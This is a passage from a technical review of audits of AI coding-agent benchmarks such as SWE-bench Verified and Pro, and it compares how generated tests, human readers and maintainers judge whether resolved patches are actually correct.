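| Absent change: the agent leaves out something that the developers changed | 4 (5.2%) | Matplotlib: both patches stop a warning about empty data in the function `convert`, but only the developers also change `update` |

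In the tuple example, the developers' reference patch may well be worse than the agent's. Python writes a tuple with one element as `(1,)`, and SymPy was leaving out the comma. The reference patch adds a comma to every tuple, so an empty one seems to come out as `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. The patch from the agent, Learn-by-interact, adds the comma only to tuples with one element. PatchDiff still flags the agent's patch because it only detects that two versions differ.

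Of the 21 supplementary changes, 13 explicitly handle situations that the developers' patches don't, for example by adding a safety check. The other eight change program logic that the developers didn't change, such as how the program calculates a value.

Supplementary changes outnumber absent ones by about five to one, and Wang and colleagues conclude that agents tend to add changes rather than leave necessary ones out. Goel and colleagues later found supporting evidence: much of the code not needed to pass the task tests adds behaviour missing from the developers' version. But the ratio in this sample probably exaggerates the tendency. The developers wrote the task tests to check their own changes, so a patch that omits one of those changes will often fail and be excluded from the sample, while a patch that adds something is much less likely to fail.

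### Wrong, right and undecidable

Wang and colleagues also judged whether the same 77 agent patches were correct, meaning that they do what the issue asks without introducing errors. They used the issue text, the results of the developer tests and the generated tests, and the code of the agent and reference patches. They found 22 incorrect (28.6%) and four correct (5.2%), and couldn't decide about the other 51 (66.2%).

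The 22 incorrect patches went wrong in four ways:

- **Regressions (11 patches).** The patch does what the issue asks but breaks something that used to work, as in sympy-22714.
- **Partial fixes (6 patches).** In a scikit-learn task, the clustering method OPTICS crashed when the user gave one of its settings as a fraction between 0 and 1. Learn-by-interact corrected some of the faulty code but not all of it, so certain fractions still cause an error.
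- **Irrelevant changes (3 patches).** In django-15104, Learn-by-interact fixed the bug by removing a dictionary key only if it exists. It also repeated a nearby line that adds an item to a list, so the list now contains duplicates.
- **Plain mistakes (2 patches).** In sympy-20801, CodeStory wrote code to catch an error called `SympifyError` without defining or importing that name. The task tests never reach the faulty line.

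Eight of the 22 incorrect patches were wrong because of a supplementary change. If all eight are among the 21 patches in the table's supplementary-change row, 38% of the supplementary changes were faulty, compared with 25% of the other differences. With so few patches, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Two of the four correct patches behaved differently from the reference because the reference patch included a change unrelated to the issue, such as converting currency codes to capitals in the shop program. For the other two, the generated test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour, like a number passed to `parse` when it expects text.

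A typical undecidable case is matplotlib-25311. In Python, *pickling* means saving an object so that it can be loaded again later. Pickling certain Matplotlib figures caused a crash because part of the figure held a reference to its canvas, the object it is drawn on, and the canvas can't be saved. CodeStory's patch sets the reference to `None` before saving and leaves it that way after loading, which is a common way to handle the problem. The developers' patch instead looks up the canvas whenever it is needed, so the canvas is available again after loading. The person who reported the issue asked only for the crash to be fixed. A Matplotlib maintainer could probably say at once whether the loaded figure needs its canvas, but neither the agent nor Wang and colleagues could consult one.

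Missing requirements are common in Verified despite OpenAI's screening. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents should learn to notice them and ask the user about them. Agents can't ask anyone during the benchmark, so they have to guess, and their guesses will sometimes differ from what the developers chose.

### From 22 patches to 11%

Wang and colleagues used the sample to estimate how many of all 877 resolved patches are incorrect. Their calculation has two parts:

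- If the sample is typical, 22/77 of the 260 divergent patches are incorrect, or about 74.
- Another 23 patches fail a developer test although PatchDiff found no difference.

That makes about 97 incorrect patches, which Wang and colleagues report as 11.0% of the total. In the body of their paper, they say this inflates the agents' resolve rates by 6.4 points on average. The abstract gives 6.2 points, as does the version they supplied for ICSE 2026, a software engineering conference. The published counts work out to about 6.5 points (97 patches over three runs of 500 tasks).

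These discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. The sample has only 77 patches, so with sampling error the true figure could be between about 9% and 14%. The calculation also treats all the undecidable patches as correct; if they were all wrong, the figure would be 31%. Patches that pass the developer tests and show no difference also count as correct, although PatchDiff evidently misses many differences.

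A slightly different calculation gives a similar estimate. Of the 77 sampled patches, 11 had already failed a developer test, and 11 of the remaining 66 were incorrect. Applying that one-in-six rate to the 215 divergent patches that pass every developer test, and adding the 68 that fail at least one, gives 104 incorrect patches, or 12%.

In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of how researchers test patches, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) prefer to quote the raw counts because the extrapolation depends on assumptions about the sample. They also insist that finding a behavioural difference is separate from judging the patch incorrect, so the 29.6% is not necessarily an error rate.

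### One person's judgement

One researcher made nearly all of these judgements alone. A second joined only when the first was unsure, so nobody would have caught a mistake the first was confident about. Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the two.

People often disagree about such questions. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 program repairs, with five judgements per repair. All five judgements agreed for only 118 repairs (62%). Another labeller might therefore have moved quite a few of the 77 patches to a different group, especially into or out of the undecidable group.

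The "incorrect" verdicts are better supported than the others. Half of the 22 patches also fail a test the developers wrote, and that failure doesn't depend on how anyone reads the issue. For the other half, there is at least a specific test that someone else can run and dispute.

But a generated test can itself be unfair. PatchDiff's repair step adjusts tests until they pass on the reference version, so whatever the reference patch does becomes the expected answer. Wu and colleagues report a similar problem in older research on Java bugs. Tests generated from the reference versions flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Ten of those 16 turned out to be wrong, and six were false alarms. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen Verified's tests, had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required some peculiarity of the reference patch.

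### Better test writers

Wang and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini to write the tests because it was cheap, and they acknowledge that a more advanced model might have done better. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026), which shares an author, Pradel, with their study, gives some idea of how much better. The DiffTestGen tool compares a project before and after a pull request, so it doesn't involve agent patches. But like PatchDiff, it has to find an input that makes two versions of a program behave differently.

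DiffTestGen first works out how a test can reach the changed code. If the changed function is internal to the project, the tool traces the calls back to a public function. It gives the language model this route and the relevant documentation, and asks for 20 tests. The model gets several chances to fix tests that don't run. The tool then marks which changed lines the tests have executed and asks for more tests aimed at the others, until the tests have reached every changed line or another round brings no improvement. It counts a difference when the two versions give different output or different types of error, and do so again when it repeats the test.

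On a set of 34 pull requests, DiffTestGen found differences in 21 with GPT-4o-mini and in 28 with the newer GPT-5-mini. Better guidance also helps. On a larger set of 439 pull requests, all with GPT-5-mini, these were the results:

| Method | Pull requests with a difference |
|---|---|
| Testora, an earlier tool without the guidance | 251 |
| Testora with 100 tests instead of 20 | 277 |
| Testora plus feedback on unexecuted lines | 261 |
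| Testora plus directions for reaching the changed code | 330 |
| DiffTestGen, with both additions | 350 |

Telling the model how to reach the code helped far more than having it write five times as many tests. PatchDiff's call traces already give similar guidance, but only for functions that developer tests call directly, and PatchDiff doesn't tell the model which lines the new tests missed. With a newer model and that feedback, it would probably find considerably more than 260 divergent patches.

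The additional differences needn't all be errors. DiffTestGen found differences in 78.2% of the pull requests across both sets, but developers normally open a pull request to change something. Hu and colleagues examined 70 pull requests where only their tool had found a difference. They had a language model compare a few of the tests for each with the developers' description of the change. It flagged seven as possible regressions, and the researchers confirmed five. With a more sensitive tool, Wang and colleagues would likewise have more divergent patches to judge, and probably more that they couldn't decide about.

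### A stronger agent

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the study with a recent model. Claude Opus 4.8, in a simple setup, resolved 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Other language models then audited each resolved patch, looking for a test that fails with the agent patch and passes with the reference patch. Counting every patch with such a test as a failure lowered the rate to 58.2%.

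The auditors reportedly found fault with 134 of the 425 resolved patches, or 31.5%. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, but that figure is the drop in percentage points over all 500 tasks. According to one passage in the appendix, this audit hadn't been run, although a table there lists it as complete. The same passage gives 122 of 421 patches (29.0%) for a similar audit, in which the agent had first written out the requirements in a structured form.

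This figure is close to PatchDiff's 29.6%, but patches may still have improved. The auditors were far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and presumably found differences that PatchDiff would have missed. Opus also resolved many tasks that the agents of 2024 couldn't.

The audit also doesn't show that three in ten patches are incorrect. The auditors worked from a *formal specification*, an exact statement of what the changed code must do, and were supposed to discard any difference that the task didn't require, which should remove some doubtful cases. But language models wrote the specifications with the reference patch in front of them, so where the issue doesn't specify a behavior, the specification may just record what the developers did. The audit also has no category for differences that can't be judged right or wrong from the issue text, which made up two-thirds of the sample that Wang and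 colleagues inspected. Its result is therefore better compared with their 29.6% than with their 11%. Audits that add stricter tests have rejected fewer patches. In *Probe to Generate* (2026), for example, the resolve rates of ten leading agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

Ma and colleagues ran the same comparison on 242 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The rate fell from 61.2% to 17.4%, so the auditors rejected more than 70% of the resolved patches. The Pro tasks that Ma and colleagues considered add or change nine functions on average, compared with two in Verified. They suggest that the task tests check a smaller part of the new behaviour in these larger changes. Larger changes also leave many more details for an agent and the developers to settle differently. Without a manual check like the one by Wang and colleagues, nobody can tell how many of the rejected patches are wrong.

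## Audits of patches counted as resolved

PatchDiff can show that a resolved patch behaves differently from the reference patch, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is a fault. Other researchers have judged resolved patches in different ways. One team read them beside the developers' code, another wrote additional tests, and a third asked the projects' maintainers whether they would accept them. A good share of the patches failed each check, for reasons that only partly overlap.

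### Reading 251 patches

The first of these audits, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It examined the patches by SWE-agent, running GPT-4, that were counted as resolving tasks from the full SWE-bench. The benchmark's results file listed 286 such patches, and the researchers kept the 251 that had passed every test according to the logs. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch, considering the issue, the files and lines each patch changed, and the purpose of each change. The whole team then discussed any disagreements.

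| Category | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments gave away the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Fix in different files or functions from the reference | 9 | 3.6% |
| Different from the reference, but correct | 76 | 30.3% |
| More comprehensive than the reference | 15 | 6.0% |

Aleithan and colleagues classify 78 of the 251 patches (31%) as incorrect, incomplete or misplaced fixes, which they blame on weak tests. Each patch is in only one category, so the 82 whose solution was revealed to the agent were not judged for correctness. Of the other 169, 46% were judged faulty. Because the agent could copy the answer for the 82, they are probably correct more often than the rest, and the share of faulty patches among all 251 is likely to be closer to 31% than to 46%.

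The paper's best-known result is that the agent's resolve rate falls from 12.47% to 3.97%. The first figure counts all 286 listed patches and the second only the 91 in the last two rows, so the drop includes the leaked solutions and 35 patches that were never reviewed. If weak tests were the only reason for removing a patch, the rate would fall from 10.9% to 7.5%. (The body of the paper gives the lower figure as 5.49%, which doesn't match its own table.)

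The results were somewhat better on SWE-bench Verified. Aleithan and colleagues found that, of the 112 patches that passed there, 14 were incorrect and 11 were incomplete, 22% in total, and none made changes in the wrong place. OpenAI's screening was not mainly meant to catch tests that accept wrong solutions, so it is unsurprising that some of these tests remained.

It is unclear how far to trust these verdicts, because the paper's own examples are shaky. Its example of an incorrect fix concerns `OrderedSet`, a Django class that keeps its items in order by storing them as dictionary keys. The issue asked for a way to iterate over the items in reverse. According to Aleithan and colleagues, the developers reversed the whole dictionary while the agent reversed only its keys, so the outputs are entirely different. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two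 patches, as described, produce the same items.

The example of an incomplete fix involves a Django safety check that raises an error when certain code runs inside an *event loop*, Python's mechanism for handling many operations at once. The developers added a setting that turns the check off. The agent made the same basic change, but its patch reportedly lacks the error handling for when there is no event loop, and the test of whether the loop is running. These are real omissions if the developers wrote those lines for the fix, but the lines may already have been in the file, in which case the agent had no need to write them. The developers wrapped the whole check in a new condition, which indented everything inside it. A diff shows an indented line as removed and added again, so any existing error handling would look like part of the developers' fix.

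Aleithan and colleagues' example of a misplaced fix is a Matplotlib task in which the developers edited `_axes.py` and the agent edited `cbook.py`. They conclude that the agent couldn't find the bug and that the tests should have failed. They may be right, but editing a different file doesn't prove it, since four systems resolved the scikit-learn task by editing a different file than the developers did.

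The category of more comprehensive fixes has the opposite problem, because extra code can make a patch wrong. In the sample that Wang and colleagues inspected, eight of the 22 incorrect patches were wrong because of something the agent had added, so extra code needs testing as much as missing code does. Aleithan and colleagues count a patch as correct if it handles extra cases, and regard such patches as a strength of language models, but the readers had no failing test to support a verdict either way.

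### A test with one value missing

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses newly generated tests to check agent patches that had passed the original ones. Its tool gives GPT-4o, a language model, the issue, the project's code and the original task tests. The model identifies the files, functions and lines where more tests would belong, then writes them. The researchers sampled 61 versions for each task, mostly at settings that make the model's output more varied, and ran the new tests on the reference patch and the agent patches. If the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided together whether the original tests had been too weak.

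One task comes from seaborn, a library for statistical charts. Its function `PolyFit` fits a curve to a set of points, and the task was to make it handle missing values. The developers' patch drops every point that lacks an x or y value. The patch from an IBM agent instead removes missing values from the x and y columns separately, then raises an error if the columns have different lengths.

The task test blanks out x and y in the same rows, so the columns stay the same length and the agent's patch passes. In the new test, one of the seven points has no x value, so the agent's version is left with six x values and seven y values and stops with an error. It would be worse if one point lacked x and another lacked y. The columns would again have equal lengths, and the program would presumably pair the wrong values and draw a wrong curve without raising an error.

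This is much stronger evidence than a reader's comparison of two diffs, because anyone can run the test and it checks behavior that the issue clearly requires.

### The grader misread its own logs

While adding tests, Yu and colleagues found that the harness sometimes misread the results of existing tests. After a test run, a parser searches the log for each test's name and result. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next. The parser took whatever came before "ok" as the name, so one task's PASS_TO_PASS list includes the description "Regression for #9362" as a test name.

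Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that looks back through the log for the real name, and used it to correct the lists. The corrections affected 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. Most did no harm to the grading, but some had let failing patches through:

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose tests proved too weak | 23 | 26 |
| Resolved patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
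| Rejected by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Rejected after the parser was repaired | 64 | 79 |
| Rejected for either reason | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Thirteen of the tasks with weak tests are in both Lite and Verified, so there are 36 different tasks. The total of 345 wrongly passed patches is the sum of the two figures in the fifth row.

The two causes overlap a good deal on Lite, where 58 patches were rejected for both reasons, but on Verified only two were. The repaired parser alone therefore exposed nearly half of the 169 patches rejected on Verified. Those rejections depend on tests the developers had already written, so they involve no new judgement about what the issue requires.

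The effect on the leaderboard was modest. In December 2024, Amazon Q Developer led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. The leader on Lite fell from 48.3% to 46.3% but stayed first. Many agents had nearly identical scores, so losing a few patches was enough to change their ranks.

On Verified, 92 of 584 patches (15.7%) failed the new tests. All 584 were for the 26 tasks where the tool had already exposed weak tests, so 15.7% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The tool also needs at least one passing agent patch to compare with the reference, so it could not examine tasks that no agent had resolved.

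### Stronger tests a year later

Yu and several new co-authors repeated the audit for *SWE-ABS*, using the 30 leading agents on Verified at the end of 2025. Those agents had 11,041 resolved patches in total. The *UTBoost* tests rejected 105 of them, or about 1%, and the *SWE-ABS* tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%.

Part of the difference comes from giving the language model more information. The newer method shows the model the reference patch, identifies the lines the patch can affect, and asks for tests that run those not yet covered. In a second stage, adapted from mutation testing, the model writes plausible but wrong versions of the fix, then writes a new test for each version that the existing tests fail to catch. The agents' resolve rates fell by an average of 11.3 percentage points without the second stage and 14.6 with it. The agent TRAE dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving from first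 place to fifth.

The 2,184 rejections include 501 from the 53 tasks whose new tests the team had to correct because the tests were tied to the reference patch. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, a rejection rate of 15.2%.

Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. One Django task was to pass the database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the reference patch first converts the password to a string. The task's tests use only string passwords, so 25 agent patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a password that isn't a string, and all 25 fail. *SWE-ABS* presents these patches as wrong, but they fail only when a user's settings contain a non-string password, such as a bare number. A maintainer might want that to work or might consider it the user's mistake.

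Two of the researchers classified 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, with the rest in smaller categories. They had no category for valid patches that the tests rejected unfairly, so the classification provides little evidence of how often that happens. Wu and colleagues make a related point about the 53 tasks, which *SWE-ABS* reports as a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%. This figure is the share of tasks with unfair tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject.

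### Would the maintainers merge it?

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers review agent patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of Verified's 500 tasks.

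The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed all 265 patches that had passed the task tests, 31 that had failed, and the reference patches for 47 of the tasks. METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written it. The maintainers worked in waves, and each wave had at most one patch per issue so that they never saw two solutions to the same problem side by side.

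METR deleted the agents' leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks on the old code, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests.

On average, 56% of the models' attempts passed the task tests. The maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or a little over a third of the patches counted as resolved.

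But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the developers' reference patches, which the projects had merged long before. Some of the rejections may reflect standards that have risen since, and others a different reviewer's taste. Most weren't for serious faults, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the reference patches at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR therefore divides the agents' merge rate by 0.68, raising it from 21% to just over 30%. This narrows the average gap between passing the tests and being merged from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. After this adjustment, a little under half of the resolved patches still wouldn't be merged.

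The adjustment is sensible but rough. It assumes that maintainers' inconsistency only leads them to reject good patches, when it might also lead them to accept bad ones. With only 47 reference patches, sampling error alone puts their true acceptance rate anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would move the gap to somewhere between 17 and 30 points. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

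The gap appears across projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 23.3 for Sphinx. The evidence that it is growing is weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results, but the standard error is 5.5 points, and scikit-learn showed the opposite trend.

### Why they said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example wordy or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean that the patch is wrong.

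The problems with the patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Many Claude Opus 4 attempts passed tests that earlier models would have failed, and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

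The maintainers could either accept a patch or request changes. On GitHub, the author normally responds to such a request by revising the patch and submitting it again. The headline of The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* makes a request for changes sound more final than it was. The agents had one attempt and never saw the feedback, whereas the reference patches had already been through review when the projects merged them. METR compares first drafts with finished work, and says the result doesn't show a limit on what agents can do. Better prompts or a single round of comments might fix many of the patches.

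The unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8 when the standard is loosened to count any patch that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable. So quite a few of the rejected patches needed only a little more work.

Blinding is also limited here because these maintainers know their projects and may have recognized a reference patch that has been in the code for years. That would tend to raise the reference patches' acceptance rate and make the agents look worse by comparison.

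### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Audit | Resolved patches judged | What counts against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 from one agent of 2024, full SWE-bench | Three readers find it incorrect, incomplete or misplaced | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents of 2024, Verified | It is incorrect, by an estimate from 77 inspected patches | 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | 584 from 2024, for 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | It fails a new test | 16% |
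| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from 30 agents of 2025 or earlier, Verified | It fails a new test | 20% |
| METR | 265 from five models of 2024 and 2025, three Verified projects | A maintainer would request changes | 63%, or about 45% after adjustment |

The middle value in this table, about a fifth, is not a reliable estimate of how many resolved patches are wrong, because the rates depend on which tasks were audited. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed 33 studies of this kind, decline to calculate a combined rate. The tests from *UTBoost*, for example, rejected 16% of the patches in a count of 26 tasks chosen because their tests were weak, but 1% in a later count of every task that the agents resolved. The agents had also changed between the two counts, but the choice of tasks is the larger difference.

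The audits also use different definitions of a bad patch. Suppose an agent fixes the shop program's crash exactly as the developers did, then adds twenty lines that check every setting and replace invalid values with defaults. Aleithan and colleagues would probably call the patch more comprehensive than the reference and count it as correct. The patch would fail a generated test that feeds in an invalid setting and requires the same behavior as the reference version. A maintainer might agree that the patch works but ask for the twenty lines to be removed. Because the standards differ, an average of these verdicts would have no clear meaning.

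Subtracting these rates from a leaderboard score does not give the true score, because every audit in the table starts from patches that passed and so can lower an agent's score but not raise it. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches cannot increase the number accepted. A full correction would also have to restore valid patches that the task tests rejected. METR assumed that there were none, and its small check mostly supported this. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

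The audits do agree on the narrower point that passing the task tests overstates how many issues an agent has properly dealt with, whether the judge is a reader, a new test or a maintainer. The best evidence that some of these patches are wrong, rather than unusual or untidy, comes from failures that don't depend on the reference patch's peculiarities, such as those exposed by the repaired parser and the seaborn test. The counts of these failures are also smaller than the audits' other counts.

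### Models of 2026

None of the audits in the table includes a model released in 2026. Ma and colleagues did apply stricter tests to one such model, Claude Opus 4.8, and these also rejected many resolved patches, about three in ten on Verified. Nobody seems to have repeated the reading by Aleithan and colleagues, or METR's review, with newer models on the same tasks.

SWE-bench Pro also has weak tests. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers reviewed tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In 9.4% of the benchmark's public tasks, the fault they named most often was tests that check too little of the requested feature. A review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that are too easy to pass produce few failures.

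*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing METR's question for 2026 models. It describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and set out what they would require before merging a solution. The requirements cover behaviour, style, the agent's own tests, and *scope* (which files a patch may touch and how much it may change). A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many requirements it meets, weighted by importance.

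Unlike the agents in METR's study, these agents receive the project's guidelines and know that they have to write tests. Even so, the best score on the full set in June 2026 was only 51.8%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest, and the published scores imply that it reached roughly 87% on the 50 easiest.

One task shows how a patch can behave correctly and still miss an essential requirement. The maintainers wanted all warnings to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints to the standard error stream. For warnings several lines long, Opus used the function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same stream. Users would see the same text as with the maintainers' preferred version, so a test comparing the current output of the two versions would pass. But if the project later changed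 where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line of each warning would go to the new place, and the rest would still go to standard error.

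## Correct patches rejected because they differ from the reference

Task tests can also fail a patch that fixes the issue. A test written for the developers' change may depend on details that aren't in the issue, such as the name of a new function or the exact value returned for bad input. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) call such tests *overspecified* in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*.

Suppose the developers of the shop program wrote a test that loads an empty settings file and also checks that `parse` still returns `None` for empty text. The issue mentions only the crash. If an agent stops the crash by changing what `parse` returns for empty text, its patch fails the test, and the benchmark counts the task as unresolved.

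Wrongful rejections are harder to prove than the wrongful acceptances in the previous audits. One failing test can show that an accepted patch is wrong, but a rejected patch may be wrong too, so someone has to read the issue and decide whether the patch resolves it.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created Verified in 2024 partly to get rid of overspecified tests. In February 2026, OpenAI went back to 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 tasks:

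- 49 have *narrow* tests, which insist on particular details of the implementation.
- 26 have *wide* tests, which check for functionality that the task description leaves out.
- 7 have other problems.

The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint includes a tool, `pyreverse`, that draws class diagrams of Python programs. The tool ignored type hints, so the diagram didn't show that an argument declared as `a: str = None` was meant to hold text. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. If an agent's patch has no function with that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, and the patch scores the same as an empty one even if it draws the correct diagram. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks whose tests need a name introduced by the fix, and OpenAI's annotators looked for unfair tests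 in 2024, but neither removed this task.

The wide tests in sympy-18199 come from a pull request that fixed three issues with SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`. The function looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0. The task description covers only this missing root, but the tests cover all three issues, and the pull request also made the function work when p isn't prime. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the missing root correctly and then failed the tests for the rest. To pass, an agent has to add features that the task description doesn't ask for, which would count as over-editing in another task.

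### A share of the hard tasks

OpenAI found flaws in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited, which it had chosen because o3 kept failing them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, but that is the share of audited tasks, and the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. Some of the other 362 tasks may be flawed too, but their tests can't have hindered o3 much. Wu and colleagues also object to using the audit as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

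Earlier estimates were lower. In June 2025, Brand and Denain reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of all Verified tasks were flawed. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* reports that SWE-bench's original creators put the highest achievable score at 87–95%, which would mean 25 to 65 tasks are impossible.

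OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible" for any model or human, but the best model in the study by Goel and colleagues must have passed at least 29 of them. It resolved 89.4% of tasks, and a model that failed every flawed task could score at most 83.6%. The best model may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the developers' fixes from its training data.

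### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu looked for overspecified tests in all 500 tasks. They gave each task's description and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task was flagged only if both models thought that some such fix would fail. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. In Verified they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. These are three of them:

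| Task | What the issue asks for | What the test requires | A fix that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-16667 | A date field should not crash when someone submits an enormous year | The result is exactly `0-0-0` | Return the submitted values, as the field does for other invalid dates |
| django-11790 | The username box on the login form should state its maximum length again | The length is stored as the number 255 | Store the text `'255'`, which produces the same web page |
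| pylint-4661 | Pylint should store its data where a common standard says, under `~/.local/share` | The data goes in the user's cache directory | Use `~/.local/share/pylint` |

Aggarwal and Hu collected failed patches for the flagged tasks from the top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard. They kept the 2,186 that had failed at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test but no PASS_TO_PASS test. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to drop only the requirements that the issue leaves open. The new tests still had to fail on the unfixed code, and to pass with the reference patch and with agent patches that had passed before. Under these tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed. No top-30 submission had resolved pylint-4661, but all 30 patches passed once the test accepted other locations.

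Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches pass. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had previously failed on those tasks then passed. Most of the newly passing patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. The new Pylint test is also too lenient, since it would accept `/tmp/pylint`, a folder for temporary files.

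METR's maintainers found far fewer valid patches among the failures, for only one of the 27 issues they checked. The 1,331 patches are about a third of everything the 30 submissions failed, a rate that would give about nine valid patches for 27 issues. But these maintainers would also have merged only a little over a third of the patches that passed. If they were equally strict with the failed ones, we would expect them to accept about three, and one isn't far off in such a small sample. Many patches that pass the loosened tests may do what the issue asks and still fall short of what a maintainer would merge.

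If all 1,331 counted as resolved, each submission would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound.

### SWE-bench Pro

The audit that led OpenAI to give up on SWE-bench Pro as well appeared in July 2026 and covered the 731 public tasks.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts. Two reviews of those tasks followed. In one, AI agents with access to each project ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

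| | Verified, February 2026 | Pro, agents and a researcher | Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Judged flawed or broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

The usual summary, that about 30% of Pro is broken, is therefore a share of all its public tasks. But it isn't the share of tasks that reject correct patches, because OpenAI counted four kinds of flaw:

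- *Overly strict tests* enforce details that the description doesn't specify. OpenAI had previously called these narrow.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer. These were the wide tests of the earlier audit.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the feature, so incomplete patches pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

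In one task, from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies it, the agent has to turn entries in a table of contents into formatted text. The description gives the spacing down to the character, with one space before the first bar, but the hidden test expects two:

```
" | Chapter 1 | 1"      description
"  | Chapter 1 | 1"     hidden test
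```

An agent that copies the example from the description fails. The requirements that Pro adds to its task descriptions, meant to make the tests fairer, can therefore cause a correct patch to fail.

The reference patch can also be wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on LessWrong the day after OpenAI's February announcement, describes a task from the project flipt. The developers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of". They fixed it later, but the benchmark took its tests from the earlier version. The test expects "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false, so an agent can pass only by reproducing the bug.

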